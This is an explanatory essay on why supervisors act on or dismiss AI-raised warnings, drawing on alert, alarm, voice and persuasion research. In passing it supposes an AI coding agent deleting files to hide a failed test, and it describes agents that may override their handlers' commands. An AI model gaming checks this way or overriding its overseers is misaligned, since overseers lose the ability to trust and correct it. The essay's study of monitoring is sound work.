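# Why supervisors act on some AI-raised warnings and ignore others

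## What an AI-raised warning is, and what counts as a good response

An AI-raised warning is any message from an AI system alerting a person that something may be wrong and may need action. AI systems now monitor patients, chat accounts, school cameras and other AI systems, and many of them send such warnings. The supervisor is the person with authority to act on the warning or set it aside, such as a manager, a nurse, a control-room operator or a reviewer of AI agents.

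According to a letter to the Canadian government by O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, the company's automated system detected the ChatGPT account of the Tumbler Ridge shooter in June 2025, eight months before the shooting in Canada. The company banned the account after human review but did not tell the police. In October 2025, school safety staff in Maryland cancelled an AI camera system's gun alert within two minutes, but police still went to the school (Baltimore County Public Schools, *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*, 2025). A general rule to take AI warnings more seriously might have helped in Canada, but it would not have helped the student in Maryland.

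### Three kinds of warning

A flag is a warning from an automated monitor that marks an item for review. OpenAI's misuse detector and the Maryland gun detector both produce flags. Such monitors scan far more material than people could; the Maryland system covers more than 7,000 cameras. Reviewers see only what the monitor marks, and they usually have no earlier view of the case.

An alert attached to a decision reaches someone who is already handling the case. For instance, sepsis-scoring software uses a patient's records to estimate how likely the patient is to have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts the nurse or doctor in charge. Software that checks prescriptions also alerts the clinician handling the case. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, distinguish active alerts, which hold up the order until the physician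 clicks or gives a reason, from passive ones, which add a line of text and let the physician carry on. With either kind, the supervisor often knows things about the patient that aren't in the software's data.

An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to do things like run code or send messages, can also question or object to its instructions while it works. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) compares such an agent to a guide dog that refuses to step into the road when a car is coming. In Mirsky's model, the agent has a standing goal, such as keeping its handler safe. It interprets the immediate command, infers the plan behind it and checks that plan against the goal. If the two conflict, the agent can propose another plan, ask for clarification or, if necessary, override the command. For example, a guide robot might object to a turn that is safe in itself because the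 route leads to a crossing its handler cannot manage.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, favours raising concerns, asking for clarification or declining to proceed over drastic action on the model's own initiative. It also favours objecting before a task starts rather than halfway through, because half-finished work can do more harm than either finishing or never starting.

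These objections reach the supervisor through the same channel as routine questions. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped work in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while requests for approval before an action made up 11%. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic cautions that it may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments. After answering a dozen questions about file names, a supervisor may approve a request to delete a customer database just as quickly.

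### Four outcomes

A warning can be true or false, and the supervisor can act on it or dismiss it. Park and colleagues counted all four combinations for drug alerts in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital. Three clinicians reviewed the medical records behind 382 alerts and judged whether each alert suited the patient and whether the physician had responded well.

| | Physician acted on the alert | Physician dismissed the alert |
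|---|---|---|
| Alert was relevant | 13 (problem caught) | 15 (real problem ignored) |
| Alert was irrelevant | 8 (needless change) | 340 (correct dismissal) |

In the six remaining cases, all with irrelevant alerts, the reviewers could not judge the response. The physicians overrode 93% of the alerts, but 340 of the 355 overrides were justified. They acted on 46% of the relevant alerts and about 2% of the irrelevant ones. They therefore ignored more than half of the relevant alerts, which the overall score does not reflect. The reviewers rated 92% of the responses as appropriate, but a physician who dismissed every alert unread would have been right 354 times out of 382, or 93% of the time.

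These alerts came from fixed rules, not AI, and the researchers drew them from 20 types that physicians often override, so the proportions are not typical of drug alerts in general. The reviewers' agreement was moderate on relevance and only fair on the physicians' responses. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies. Override rates ranged from 46% to 96%, and the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. That share was at least 63% for drug allergy alerts and ranged from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. An auditor therefore cannot determine from a high dismissal rate alone whether supervisors used good judgement.

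The sensible goal is selective response, which means acting on true warnings and dismissing false ones. Research on AI advice uses much the same standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, describes appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones, so that people neither accept bad advice nor reject good advice.

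### Base rates, false alarms and silence

Most warnings from a decent detector can be false when real problems are rare. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 tasks done by AI agents, and 10 of them contain real misconduct. The base rate, the share of all cases that have the problem, is 1%. The monitor flags nine of the ten. The tenth is a miss, a real problem that gets no warning. The monitor also flags 10% of the 990 harmless tasks, which adds 99 false alarms (warnings when nothing is wrong). The supervisor receives 108 warnings, of which nine are true. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of warnings that are true, is 9/108, or about 8%.

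In general, if *b* is the base rate, *h* the share of real problems that the monitor flags and *f* the share of harmless cases that it flags, then

PPV = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If the same monitor is used in a setting where 10% of tasks contain misconduct, it produces 90 true flags and 90 false ones, so the PPV rises to 50% with no change to the software. A supervisor therefore can't work out how often flags will be true from a vendor's figure for the share of problems caught alone.

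Two kinds of behaviour matter here. Compliance is acting when a warning is given. Reliance is taking the absence of a warning as a sign that all is well. In the first example compliance concerns the 108 flagged tasks, and reliance concerns the other 892, one of which hides real misconduct. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, review evidence that the two respond to different errors. False alarms weaken compliance, because people start to spend time verifying each alarm before they respond. Misses weaken reliance, because people go back to watching for themselves. (Researchers on AI advice often use "reliance" for any acceptance of advice, which blurs this difference.)

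Counting actions after warnings can also flatter the warning system, since a nurse may have been about to call the doctor anyway. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* sets a stricter test of compliance, in which a necessary action must be more likely with the warning than without it:

P(action | needed, warning) > P(action | needed, no warning).

If the inequality is reversed, the result is reactance, meaning that the warning makes people less likely to do what the situation requires. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) includes the same baseline by classifying decisions according to the person's own judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision. Under this scheme, a true warning helps when the supervisor would otherwise have been wrong, and a false one does harm when it overturns a correct judgement.

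### Noticing, believing, endorsing and acting

A warning can fail at several points before anyone acts on it. *A Communication--Human Information Processing (C--HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* (Conzola and Wogalter, 2001) describes a sequence from attention through comprehension, beliefs and motivation to behaviour, and a warning can stall at any stage. *The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012), which draws on disaster research, likewise puts reception, attention and comprehension first. Four steps are enough for auditing a warning route.

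A supervisor must notice a warning before responding to it, and records often don't show whether this happened. The passive alerts in Seoul required no response, so an override could mean that the physician had considered the alert or had never read it.

Believing a warning means accepting that the problem is probably real. To decide what to do, people also consider whether the proposed action would work and what they think of those involved, as *From perception to action in public health emergencies* explains in its account of Lindell and Perry's model.

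Endorsement is a supervisor's favourable judgement of a concern, including willingness to act on it. The term comes from research on voice, which means suggestions or concerns that employees raise unprompted with someone who can act on them. Supervisors often believe a concern without endorsing it. Poly and colleagues found that "will monitor" was one of the two most frequent reasons physicians gave for overriding drug alerts. A physician who enters that reason may fully believe the alert but prefer another remedy, yet the log records a dismissal. OpenAI's reviewers took the flag seriously enough to impose a ban but judged that it fell short of the threshold for calling the police.

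Acting on a warning is the last step, and logs can overstate how often it happens. The Seoul hospital's logs listed 182 of the 382 alerts as heeded. Checking the medical records lowered that count to 27 at most, because many physicians had withdrawn an order after the alert and then reissued the same prescription within 48 hours.

### What each body of evidence can show

Most research on how people respond to warnings did not involve an AI that can write a paragraph. The firmest measurements come from alarm studies, in which the experimenter knows which alarms are true, sets the error rate and records what people do. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, for example, compares how much evidence participants required before acting when they worked alone with how much they required after a red or a green cue. But a red cue gives no reasons and cannot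 answer a question, so these experiments provide much evidence about how the number and accuracy of warnings affect people's responses, and very little about how the content does.

Voice research deals with content and rank, and it studies human senders, who have motives and careers. *What's in a word?* (Schreurs, Hamstra and Davidson, 2019) summarises literature in which managers respond to an employee's trustworthiness and status as well as to the suggestion. Its three laboratory experiments varied the phrasing of a suggestion and the distance between employee and supervisor, and measured endorsement, but they did not vary whether the suggestion was right. A higher endorsement score in such a study means a more receptive supervisor, which is good only if the concern is sound. Much of this work also concerns ideas for improvement, where a week's delay does little harm, whereas a warning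 about a deteriorating patient is more urgent.

Persuasion experiments isolate the effects of wording and source more cleanly, but they mostly measure people's attitudes after reading a message, and attitudes don't reliably predict action. Drnec and colleagues cite operators who reported high trust in an automated system and then switched to manual control, and others who reported low trust but relied on it, particularly under heavy workload.

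An AI that writes in sentences has something in common with each of these sources. Like an alarm, it can issue many warnings, so supervisors gain experience of its errors, and findings about false alarms should apply to it reasonably well. Its mistakes can also repeat across many conversations, as Anthropic's constitution notes.

Like an employee, an AI can give reasons and propose alternatives, and people seem to judge it partly by the standards they apply to colleagues. Participants in *Working with Agentic `Teammates'* (2026) judged an agent's conduct by human etiquette, though they wondered whether it should apply, and some strongly resisted being directed by an agent. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), 20 of 28 participants thought it bad behaviour when an AI rejected its user's instructions and took information to a superior instead. Five gave mixed verdicts, generally because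 the AI seemed to be protecting people's safety. The sample was small, the scenario was fictional and looked military, and the study measured disapproval of the AI, not whether a superior would ignore its report. Still, it suggests that findings about rank and going over someone's head in human workplaces are worth applying cautiously to AI.

A manager may discount a warning from an employee who seems to be angling for promotion, or give extra weight to one from an employee who risks a job by speaking up. Neither inference works for an AI, which has no career, although a supervisor may well wonder about the vendor's interests. An AI can also write a false warning as fluently as a true one, a problem that simple alarms don't have. Wording that makes supervisors more receptive to every warning will produce more needless action as well as more useful action.

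An AI agent may also know less about the situation than an employee in the same position. Anthropic's constitution gives the example of a model that finds apparent evidence of fraud during a task. The model may not know of a legitimate business reason for what it found, or that other people are already investigating. Somebody may also have planted the evidence to provoke an intervention. A supervisor who dismisses the warning may be covering something up or may know the explanation.

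## How closely a supervisor examines a warning

A supervisor who has noticed a warning can judge it at a glance by its sender, its severity label and perhaps its length. The supervisor can also open the log or the patient's record and check whether the evidence supports the claim. A true warning and a false one can carry the same label, and then the supervisor can tell them apart only by checking the evidence.

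The heuristic-systematic model, which the psychologist Shelly Chaiken first developed to explain persuasion, describes when people examine a message closely and when they rely on simple cues. The experiments behind it used human speakers, printed product descriptions and mostly student readers, so applying it to AI-raised warnings is an extrapolation.

### Effort and confidence

Chaiken and Ledgerwood, in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, describe two ways of judging a message. Heuristic processing relies on easily noticed cues, such as the sender's credentials, and on simple rules learned from experience, such as "experts know best". People may apply such a rule without realising it, but it has to come to mind and seem reliable for the case at hand. (Many of the rules people apply to AI come from their beliefs about machines in general.) Systematic processing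 is careful examination of the content, which takes more effort and usually leaves people more confident in their judgement.

Two principles determine how much effort people put into a judgement. The least-effort principle is that people prefer the easier method when all else is equal. The sufficiency principle is that they also want a certain degree of confidence, called the sufficiency threshold, before they settle on a judgement. The confidence gap is the difference between this threshold and the confidence they have. People first try to close the gap with cues, and they stop if the cues are enough. If a gap remains, they examine the content until it closes, provided they are able to.

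Careful examination therefore needs both motivation and ability. People are more motivated the further their confidence falls below the level they want. Ability depends on knowledge of the subject, free attention and time. A supervisor without time may have to rely on the cue, however motivated they are.

Suppose a monitor flags an AI coding agent for deleting 40 files from a shared folder after finishing its task. The flag is labelled "low severity, probable clean-up". Two reviewers receive it, and their confidence that nothing is wrong can be scored from 0 to 100 (the numbers are invented).

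| | Reviewer with a small gap | Reviewer with a large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Has closed dozens of similar flags | New to this agent, and must explain the decision to the customer team that owns the folder |
| Confidence before reading the label | 75 | 50 |
| Confidence wanted | 80 | 95 |
| Confidence after reading the label | 85 | 60 |
| Next step | Closes the flag | Opens the log |

The first reviewer isn't necessarily careless. If nearly all such flags are harmless, closing them quickly is usually right and leaves time for other work. But the reviewer would have closed this one just as quickly if the agent had deleted the files to hide a failed test.

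### What the experiments found

*Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message Cues in Persuasion* (Chaiken, 1980) reported two experiments. In the first, students read an interview with a university administrator who either praised undergraduates or insulted them. The administrator then gave either two or six arguments for an unpopular position, such as moving the university to a trimester system. Some students expected to discuss that topic at a later session, which gave them a reason to get it right. The others expected to discuss a different topic. The analysis covered 183 students.

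Students who expected to discuss the topic changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the administrator's likability made no significant difference to them. Among the other students, likability had a significant effect and the number of arguments did not. The students who expected a discussion also spent longer reading and remembered more of the arguments.

The contrast is weaker than that summary suggests. Direct tests found no significant difference between the two groups in their response to arguments or to likability. Among involved students, most of the effect of extra arguments came from those who read the unlikable administrator. Their opinions moved 3.28 points on a 15-point scale after six arguments and 0.48 after two, compared with 2.79 and 2.20 for the likable administrator. Students rated the likable administrator as more expert and more trustworthy, so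 liking may not have persuaded them.

In the second experiment, 80 students in Toronto read either one argument for switching to trimesters from a likable speaker or five from an unlikable one. When the change was years away, the likable speaker moved opinions by 4.68 points and the unlikable speaker by 2.18. When the change was close, the shifts were 2.78 and 3.73 points, not a significant difference. This time the direct test of the difference between the groups was significant. But each speaker always gave the same number of arguments, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the speaker from that of the arguments.

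Chaiken and Maheswaran separated them in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994). Participants read a description of a new telephone answering machine that appeared to come from either *Consumer Reports*, a respected testing magazine, or a Kmart sales pamphlet. The arguments for the machine were strong, weak or an ambiguous mixture. To vary the task's importance, the researchers told some participants that they belonged to a small group whose views would count heavily, and that the machine would go on sale in their area. They told the others that they were among many respondents whose individual opinions mattered little, and that the machine would be sold elsewhere. The two sources, three kinds of argument and two levels of importance made 12 conditions.

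| Importance of the task | Arguments | What shaped attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Strong, weak or ambiguous | The source alone |
| High | Clear, and at odds with the source | The arguments alone |
| High | Clear, and in line with the source | The source and the arguments, each separately |
| High | Ambiguous | The source and the arguments, with the source also colouring how people read the arguments |

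The low-importance result is the most worrying for anyone who sends warnings. These participants liked the machine equally well whether the case for it was good or bad. A supervisor who treated flags this way could sort good ones from bad only as well as the labels allowed. The instructions that produced this result also put participants in a position like that of a reviewer in a large pool who believes a colleague will check the flag later.

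The three results for important tasks correspond to three things the second reviewer might find in the agent's log. If the log plainly shows the agent deleting failed test results, this overrides the reassuring label. If it shows an instruction to delete those 40 files, the log and the label both reassure the reviewer, who ends up more confident than either alone would justify. If it shows only an instruction to "tidy the folder", with no list of files, the label makes the innocent reading seem more natural, and the reviewer may think the log has confirmed the label when the label had already influenced how they read the log. Careful examination is therefore a weaker safeguard when the evidence is ambiguous, as it often will be in cases that reach a person.

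People with little at stake sometimes look closely too. In 1991, Maheswaran and Chaiken reported that participants with an unimportant task examined a message carefully only when its content clashed with what the cue had led them to expect, while those with an important task examined it carefully either way. The sufficiency principle explains the difference, since the cue alone can make people with little at stake confident enough, but a clash lowers their confidence below the level they want. Even a tired reviewer might look again at a flag labelled "low severity" if its first line mentions deleted patient records.

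### What the supervisor wants from the judgement

So far the reader has wanted to be right, which the model calls accuracy motivation. Chaiken and colleagues later added two motives that favour a particular answer. Defence motivation is the wish to protect one's existing beliefs, interests or self-image. Impression motivation is the wish to hold views that suit other people. Either can lead to quick judgement or hard thinking, but both lead people to choose and interpret evidence selectively, usually without noticing.

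Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe a 1996 experiment on impression motivation in which participants expected to discuss a public issue with a partner whose opinion they knew. Some first read stories about getting along with people, and others read stories about finding the truth. Everyone then read a balanced essay. The two groups listed about the same number of thoughts on the issue, but the first group's thoughts and final opinions leaned towards the partner's side. Similarly, a reviewer whose boss thinks the monitor is a nuisance can study a log for ten minutes and still end up agreeing with the boss. An auditor who measured only how long reviewers spent on a flag, or how much they wrote about it, would miss this bias.

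The evidence cited for defence motivation includes a 1997 study in which students read a poll about a campus issue that affected their own interests. Students rated the poll as more reliable when it favoured them. When they also had arguments to read, those who saw an unfavourable poll seemed to become less confident and turn to the arguments, which they read in a self-serving way. Those who saw a favourable poll seemed to accept it without looking much further. By the same reasoning, a manager may accept an all-clear at once but search a warning about their own project for flaws, especially if it threatens their ego.

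People who must justify a decision to an audience whose views they don't know tend to criticise their own reasoning in advance, which can make their judgements more accurate. In one experiment, business students negotiated the purchase of a car, and some expected an experienced negotiator and a psychologist to review their decisions. Those students were more likely to drop the assumption that one side's gain must be the other's loss, and they tended to reach better joint deals. If people already know what the audience wants to hear, they can simply go along with it.

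### Is credibility a shortcut or evidence?

In Chaiken's experiments, people use the source as a cue so that they can avoid reading the message. In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, a rival account from the same period, the source can affect persuasion in more ways. Petty and Cacioppo call thoughtful persuasion the central route and low-thought persuasion the peripheral route. In both models, people think carefully when they are motivated and able to, but the models differ on how the routes combine. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe the elaboration likelihood model's two routes as mutually exclusive, but Petty has written that some mixing is likely at most levels of thought, with cues losing influence as thought increases. In the heuristic-systematic model, a cue can keep its full influence even when people read the message carefully.

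Petty and Briñol explain in *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion* that any feature of the source, message, recipient or setting can affect attitudes through any of the model's key processes. Someone giving a warning little thought may accept it because the sender is an expert. Someone giving it moderate thought may use the sender's expertise to decide whether to read it carefully. Someone already thinking hard may treat the expertise as further evidence. In a 1983 study of people giving moderate thought, an attractive source made readers examine arguments more carefully, which increased agreement with strong arguments and reduced agreement with weak ones. An AI system's good reputation could therefore make supervisors less likely to accept a poorly supported warning.

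In *How leaders are persuaded*, Li, Wu and Ma (2021) applied the elaboration likelihood model to employee voice. They surveyed 168 pairs of employees and leaders at firms in Zhejiang, China. Employees rated their own credibility, with items such as "I am an expert in what I do", and their mood at work over the past week. Leaders rated how much they endorsed that employee's suggestions, how obligated they felt to the organisation, and how flexible their thinking was.

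Li and colleagues class an employee's credibility as issue-relevant information, which works through the central route, and the employee's good mood as a peripheral cue. Both were associated with higher endorsement. Among leaders with a strong sense of obligation, endorsement rose with credibility (a slope of 0.21) and was unrelated to mood, while among those with a weak sense of obligation it rose with mood (0.38) and was unrelated to credibility. When leaders were compared by how flexibly they think, mood was related to endorsement only among the less flexible. Li and colleagues also expected flexible leaders to give credibility more weight, but the data did not support this.

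These results on credibility look like the reverse of Chaiken and Maheswaran's. Their unmotivated readers relied on the source, whereas in the Zhejiang firms it was motivated leaders who gave weight to credibility. The conflict may be smaller than it appears, because "credibility" in the 1994 experiment meant the name of a publication, which anyone can use without effort, while a leader learns a colleague's expertise over months of working together. A leader who cares little may never have learned it or may not bother to recall it. Workplace suggestions are also often ambiguous, and in the 1994 experiment the source influenced even motivated readers when the arguments were ambiguous.

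Employees who know their jobs well probably also make better suggestions, and leaders who care may simply notice that quality. The survey did not measure the content of the suggestions, so it can't show whether leaders were responding to the employee's expertise or to a good idea. Employees also rated their own credibility, perhaps too generously, and a survey at one point in time can't show which factor caused which.

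Researchers disagree in a similar way about speakers who sound confident. *Paralinguistic Features Communicated through Voice can Affect Appraisals of Confidence and Evaluative Judgments* reports that some think listeners use a confident voice as a simple cue to credibility, while others think it changes how much listeners think about the message.

Information about the source of an AI-raised warning can be a cue or evidence about whether the warning is true. A well-known AI company's name on the flag is a cue, while the share of the monitor's past flags that were true is evidence, because it estimates the PPV. But people don't always weigh such evidence carefully. In a 1998 experiment that Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe, students were told that 80% of fellow students in a poll supported or opposed a new exam. The poll had covered either ten people or 1,000. Students whom the exam would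 affect gave more weight to the larger poll, while the others were swayed equally by both. A reviewer with little at stake might likewise give "90% of past flags confirmed" the same weight whether it was based on ten flags or many more.

### One process or two

Kruglanski and Thompson argue in *Persuasion by a Single Route* (1999) that the distinction between cues and arguments is a mistake. In their "unimodel", both are evidence, and people reason from both in the same way. "This chemical destroys the ozone layer" supports a ban for someone who believes such chemicals should be banned, just as "An expert wants a ban" does for someone who believes experts are right. Either kind can be short or long, easy or difficult.

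They suspected that earlier experiments had not separated the kind of evidence from how hard it was to use. In a table of 13 well-known studies, they judged the cue easier to process than the arguments in every one. The cue also came before the arguments in nine, though in two of the studies, including Chaiken's from 1980, it was about as long as the arguments. Evidence is also harder to classify than the models suggest. In 1980, Chaiken used the number of arguments to represent a message's content, but Chaiken and Ledgerwood list it among the cues.

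So Kruglanski and Thompson made the cue harder to use. Students read a one-page résumé of a man who supported compulsory final exams, which presented him as an expert on either university curricula or physical education. When the exams might affect the students, those who read about the curriculum expert were more favourable to them (0.22 against −0.95 on a scale from −4 to 4). When the exams would not affect them, his expertise made no significant difference. Cues usually have more influence on people whom the issue does not affect, so this result was the opposite of the usual finding. In a later experiment, some students had to keep a nine-digit number in mind while they read. The distraction removed the advantage of the expert's long résumé, but a two-sentence summary of his expertise was persuasive with or without it.

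Arguments usually have more effect on people with a lot at stake. In an experiment with 174 students, longer arguments later in the text followed this pattern, but brief opening arguments had more effect on students with little at stake. Both sets were arguments, so the difference must have come from their length, their position or both.

Defenders of the dual-process models can reply that the messages in the résumé experiments mixed strong and weak arguments, and that a cue should bias careful reading of such messages. Kruglanski and Thompson checked this with the thoughts that students listed afterwards. The long résumé worked through students' thoughts about the exams in general and through new arguments of their own, not by changing what they thought of the arguments in the message. The short summary did change what they thought of those arguments, as Chaiken and Maheswaran had found.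 Biased reading is therefore real, but it does not explain the effect of the long résumé, or why that résumé failed to sway students with little at stake.

The criticism applies less to the elaboration likelihood model, because in that model information about a source can also serve as an argument. Fifteen commentaries on the article followed, including replies from Chaiken's and Petty's groups, and Kruglanski and Thompson answered them in *The illusory second mode, or the cue is the message*. Someone designing a warning route doesn't need to resolve much of this dispute, because all three models give motivation and ability the same central role. The unimodel adds a practical caution that supervisors also need time and a reason to read a long document about an AI's reliability.

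### Predictions for AI-raised warnings

If these accounts carry over to AI, supervisors with more at stake in a decision should be more selective, so their responses to well-supported and poorly supported warnings should differ more. If they instead act on more warnings of every kind, they are being cautious, and the model does not explain their behaviour. The prediction assumes that supervisors have time to read the warnings. If they don't, a higher stake should make little difference to how well they tell good warnings from bad ones.

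The models lead to different predictions about which supervisors a statement of the AI's reliability will influence. If the statement works as a cue, it should matter most to supervisors with little at stake, and to those with more at stake mainly when the evidence is ambiguous. Li and colleagues' results suggest that it will have more influence on supervisors who feel responsible for the outcome. Under the unimodel, the effect depends on the statement's length, so a one-line accuracy figure should influence hurried supervisors, while a page of test results should influence only those with the time and motivation to study it. An experiment that varied both the length of the statement and the supervisor's stake could distinguish between these accounts.

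When a log is ambiguous, reviewers who see the AI's severity label first will probably interpret the log to fit the label. This bias should be weaker among reviewers who record their own interpretation before they see the label. If the log is clear, the order should matter much less.

A supervisor's reason for endorsing a concern may also affect whether the endorsement lasts. When Chaiken's researchers telephoned the students about ten days later, those with little at stake who had read the likable administrator's message had lost more than a third of their opinion change, while the involved students' opinions had not changed significantly in that time. A supervisor who endorses an AI's concern because of its source should therefore be more likely to drop the matter before acting than one who has examined the evidence.

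## Choosing how readily the AI should warn

Most detectors produce a score, such as an estimated probability that a patient has sepsis or that an AI agent has broken a rule. Somebody has to choose a threshold, the score at which the system sends a warning. Lowering the threshold catches more real problems but also flags more harmless cases, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both missed problems and false alarms requires a better detector.

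Choosing how readily the AI should warn is harder because supervisors don't answer every flag. The share they answer depends partly on how often earlier flags were true. Nearly all the measurements of this effect come from simple alarms.

### A low threshold and a high one

Suppose an AI monitor examines 10,000 cases, of which 50 contain a real problem. Detector A has a low threshold and flags 90% of the real problems and 5% of the harmless cases. Detector B has a high threshold and flags 70% of the real problems and 0.5% of the harmless cases.

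| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 45 | 35 |
| False flags | about 498 | about 50 |
| PPV | 8% | 41% |
| Real problems with no flag | 5 | 15 |
| Problems handled if people answer every flag | 45 | 35 |
| Problems handled if people answer flags at the PPV rate | about 4 | about 14 |

The last row assumes that the share of flags supervisors act on equals the share that are true, but that they can't tell true flags from false ones. With detector A, they act on 8.3% of flags, which includes about 4 of the 45 true ones. With detector B, they act on 41.3%, which includes about 14 of the 35 true ones. Supervisors therefore handle nearly four times as many problems with B, the stricter detector, even though it misses three times as many.

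A and B could almost be the same software at two settings. A standard measure of how well a detector separates real problems from harmless cases, known as *d′*, is 2.9 for A and 3.1 for B. The difference in PPV comes almost entirely from the threshold and the size of the harmless group, since flagging even 5% of 9,950 harmless cases produces about 500 false warnings.

When dangers are rare, the PPV often stays low even with a very strict threshold, as Getty, Swets and colleagues point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995). An extreme case comes from air traffic control in West Africa, where a system warns controllers when two aircraft may come too close. Experts reviewed 315 of its alerts from an 11-month period and judged 313 false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024).

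Good supervision can also lower the PPV. *Why better operators receive worse warnings* explains that skilled operators prevent some of the events that should trigger a warning, which makes the remaining warnings less informative. If supervisors cut the number of real problems in the example from 50 to 25, detector B's PPV would drop from 41% to 26%. A threshold that suited the first month may therefore be too low a year later.

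### When a flag is worth answering

Answering a flag costs something, and it averts a loss only if the flag is true. If a check costs *c* and catching a real problem averts a loss of *L*, answering pays on average when

PPV > *c* / *L*.

*Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026) used this rule in a laboratory experiment where people could pay $5 to avoid a possible loss of $20. Someone who cares only about the average result should pay when the chance of the loss is above 25%.

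Now suppose that each check in the worked example takes an hour and each missed problem takes 100 hours to repair. The break-even PPV is 1%, so every flag from either detector is worth checking. After subtracting the time spent on checks, supervisors who checked every flag would save about 3,960 hours with detector A, which has the lower threshold, and about 3,420 with detector B.

If the supervisors matched their responses to the PPV, they would save only about 330 hours with A and 1,410 with B. The high threshold would then be much better, although the hours assigned to each outcome haven't changed. Matching can also waste effort. If the break-even PPV were 25%, supervisors should answer all of B's flags and none of A's, but those who matched would answer 41% of B's and 8% of A's.

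A detector's average PPV can mislead whoever sets the threshold. If detector A flags everything that B flags, moving from B to A adds about 458 flags, of which 10 are true. The added flags have a PPV of only 2%, so the move is worthwhile only if missing a problem is at least 46 times as bad as having to do a check. If the break-even PPV is 5%, A's average of 8% makes it look worthwhile, but B would have the greater net benefit.

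### Matching, ignoring and slowing down

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond to warnings more slowly or less often after experiencing false alarms. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured it with 138 students who had to respond to alarms during a demanding task. The share of true alarms was 25%, 50% or 75%. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they could expect to be true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% or so took an all-or-nothing approach.

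Getty and colleagues measured how quickly people responded to alarms while busy with a tracking task. Responses were fast when the PPV was high and mostly slow when it was low. At intermediate values, responses fell into a fast group and a slow group. Given the experiment's bonuses and penalties, these strategies were close to the best available. A slow response to an unreliable alarm may therefore be a reasonable judgement about how best to spend time rather than a lapse.

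Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found less matching than Bliss and colleagues did. In the first of their four experiments, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did mental arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. A red light meant a container might be faulty, and students had five seconds to send it for rework or let it pass.

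In all five groups, the system caught 80% of faulty containers and flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied only the share of containers that were faulty, which gave the groups PPVs from 0.1 to 0.9. Participants gained as many points for a right decision as they lost for a wrong one, so the break-even PPV was 0.5.

By the second half of the experiment, students answered about 16% of alarms when the PPV was 0.1 and almost all of them when it was 0.7 or 0.9. Students in the three groups with PPVs of 0.5 or less appeared to match their response rate to the PPV only when their results were averaged. Of these 35 students, 16 ignored nearly every alarm, three answered nearly every alarm, and 16 answered some and ignored others. This last group tended to respond slightly more often than matching would predict.

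Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If a share *p* of alarms are true and a person responds to the same share at random, each decision has a *p*² + (1 − *p*)² chance of being correct. At a PPV of 0.3 that is 58%, whereas ignoring every alarm would be right 70% of the time. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these students were reluctant to do nothing when an alarm sounded and settled on a compromise.

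For someone auditing a warning route, differences between individuals matter as much as the average. A team that answers 8% of its flags might have 12 people who each answer one flag in 12, or one person who answers every flag and 11 who answer none. In the second team, a real problem gets attention only if the flag goes to the one person who answers.

Ignoring most alarms can maximise the number of correct decisions and still be dangerous, because a miss may do far more harm than a false alarm. Ugarov and colleagues note that the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where a blowout killed 11 workers in 2010, had its general safety alarm switched off so that false alarms wouldn't wake people at 3 a.m. Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring people to respond to every alarm when a miss is much worse than a false alarm and nobody can check whether an alarm is real. Airline pilots must already respond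 to every alert about a possible collision with another aircraft.

### When people can check the warning

The students in that first experiment had no information besides the alarm. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 students check each container before deciding. Each check took about eight seconds and interrupted their arithmetic. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, students checked most of them, and 98% of their decisions about alarms were correct. When 70% of alarms were true, students more often acted without checking, and only 82% of their decisions were correct.

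This checking took time from the other task. Students in the three groups with the lowest PPVs completed about 61 supply orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. When a third experiment nearly doubled the time each check took, students checked only slightly less. In a fourth, students had an additional task, and those whose alarms had a PPV of 0.1 went back to ignoring most of them. Having other tasks to do seems to discourage checking more than the effort of each check does.

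An AI-raised warning usually comes with a log, a patient's record or a piece of code that the supervisor can open, so it resembles the second experiment more than the first. Detector A may therefore suit a team with time to check 543 flags, while a team with time for 100 would probably do better with B.

Air traffic controllers can check an alert against their radar screens, and they don't always show a cry-wolf effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five US facilities. Of these alerts, 47% were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond late. Controllers had often acted before the alert appeared, so their good record may reflect their own watchfulness more than their trust in the alerts. A comparison of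 five facilities could also miss a modest effect.

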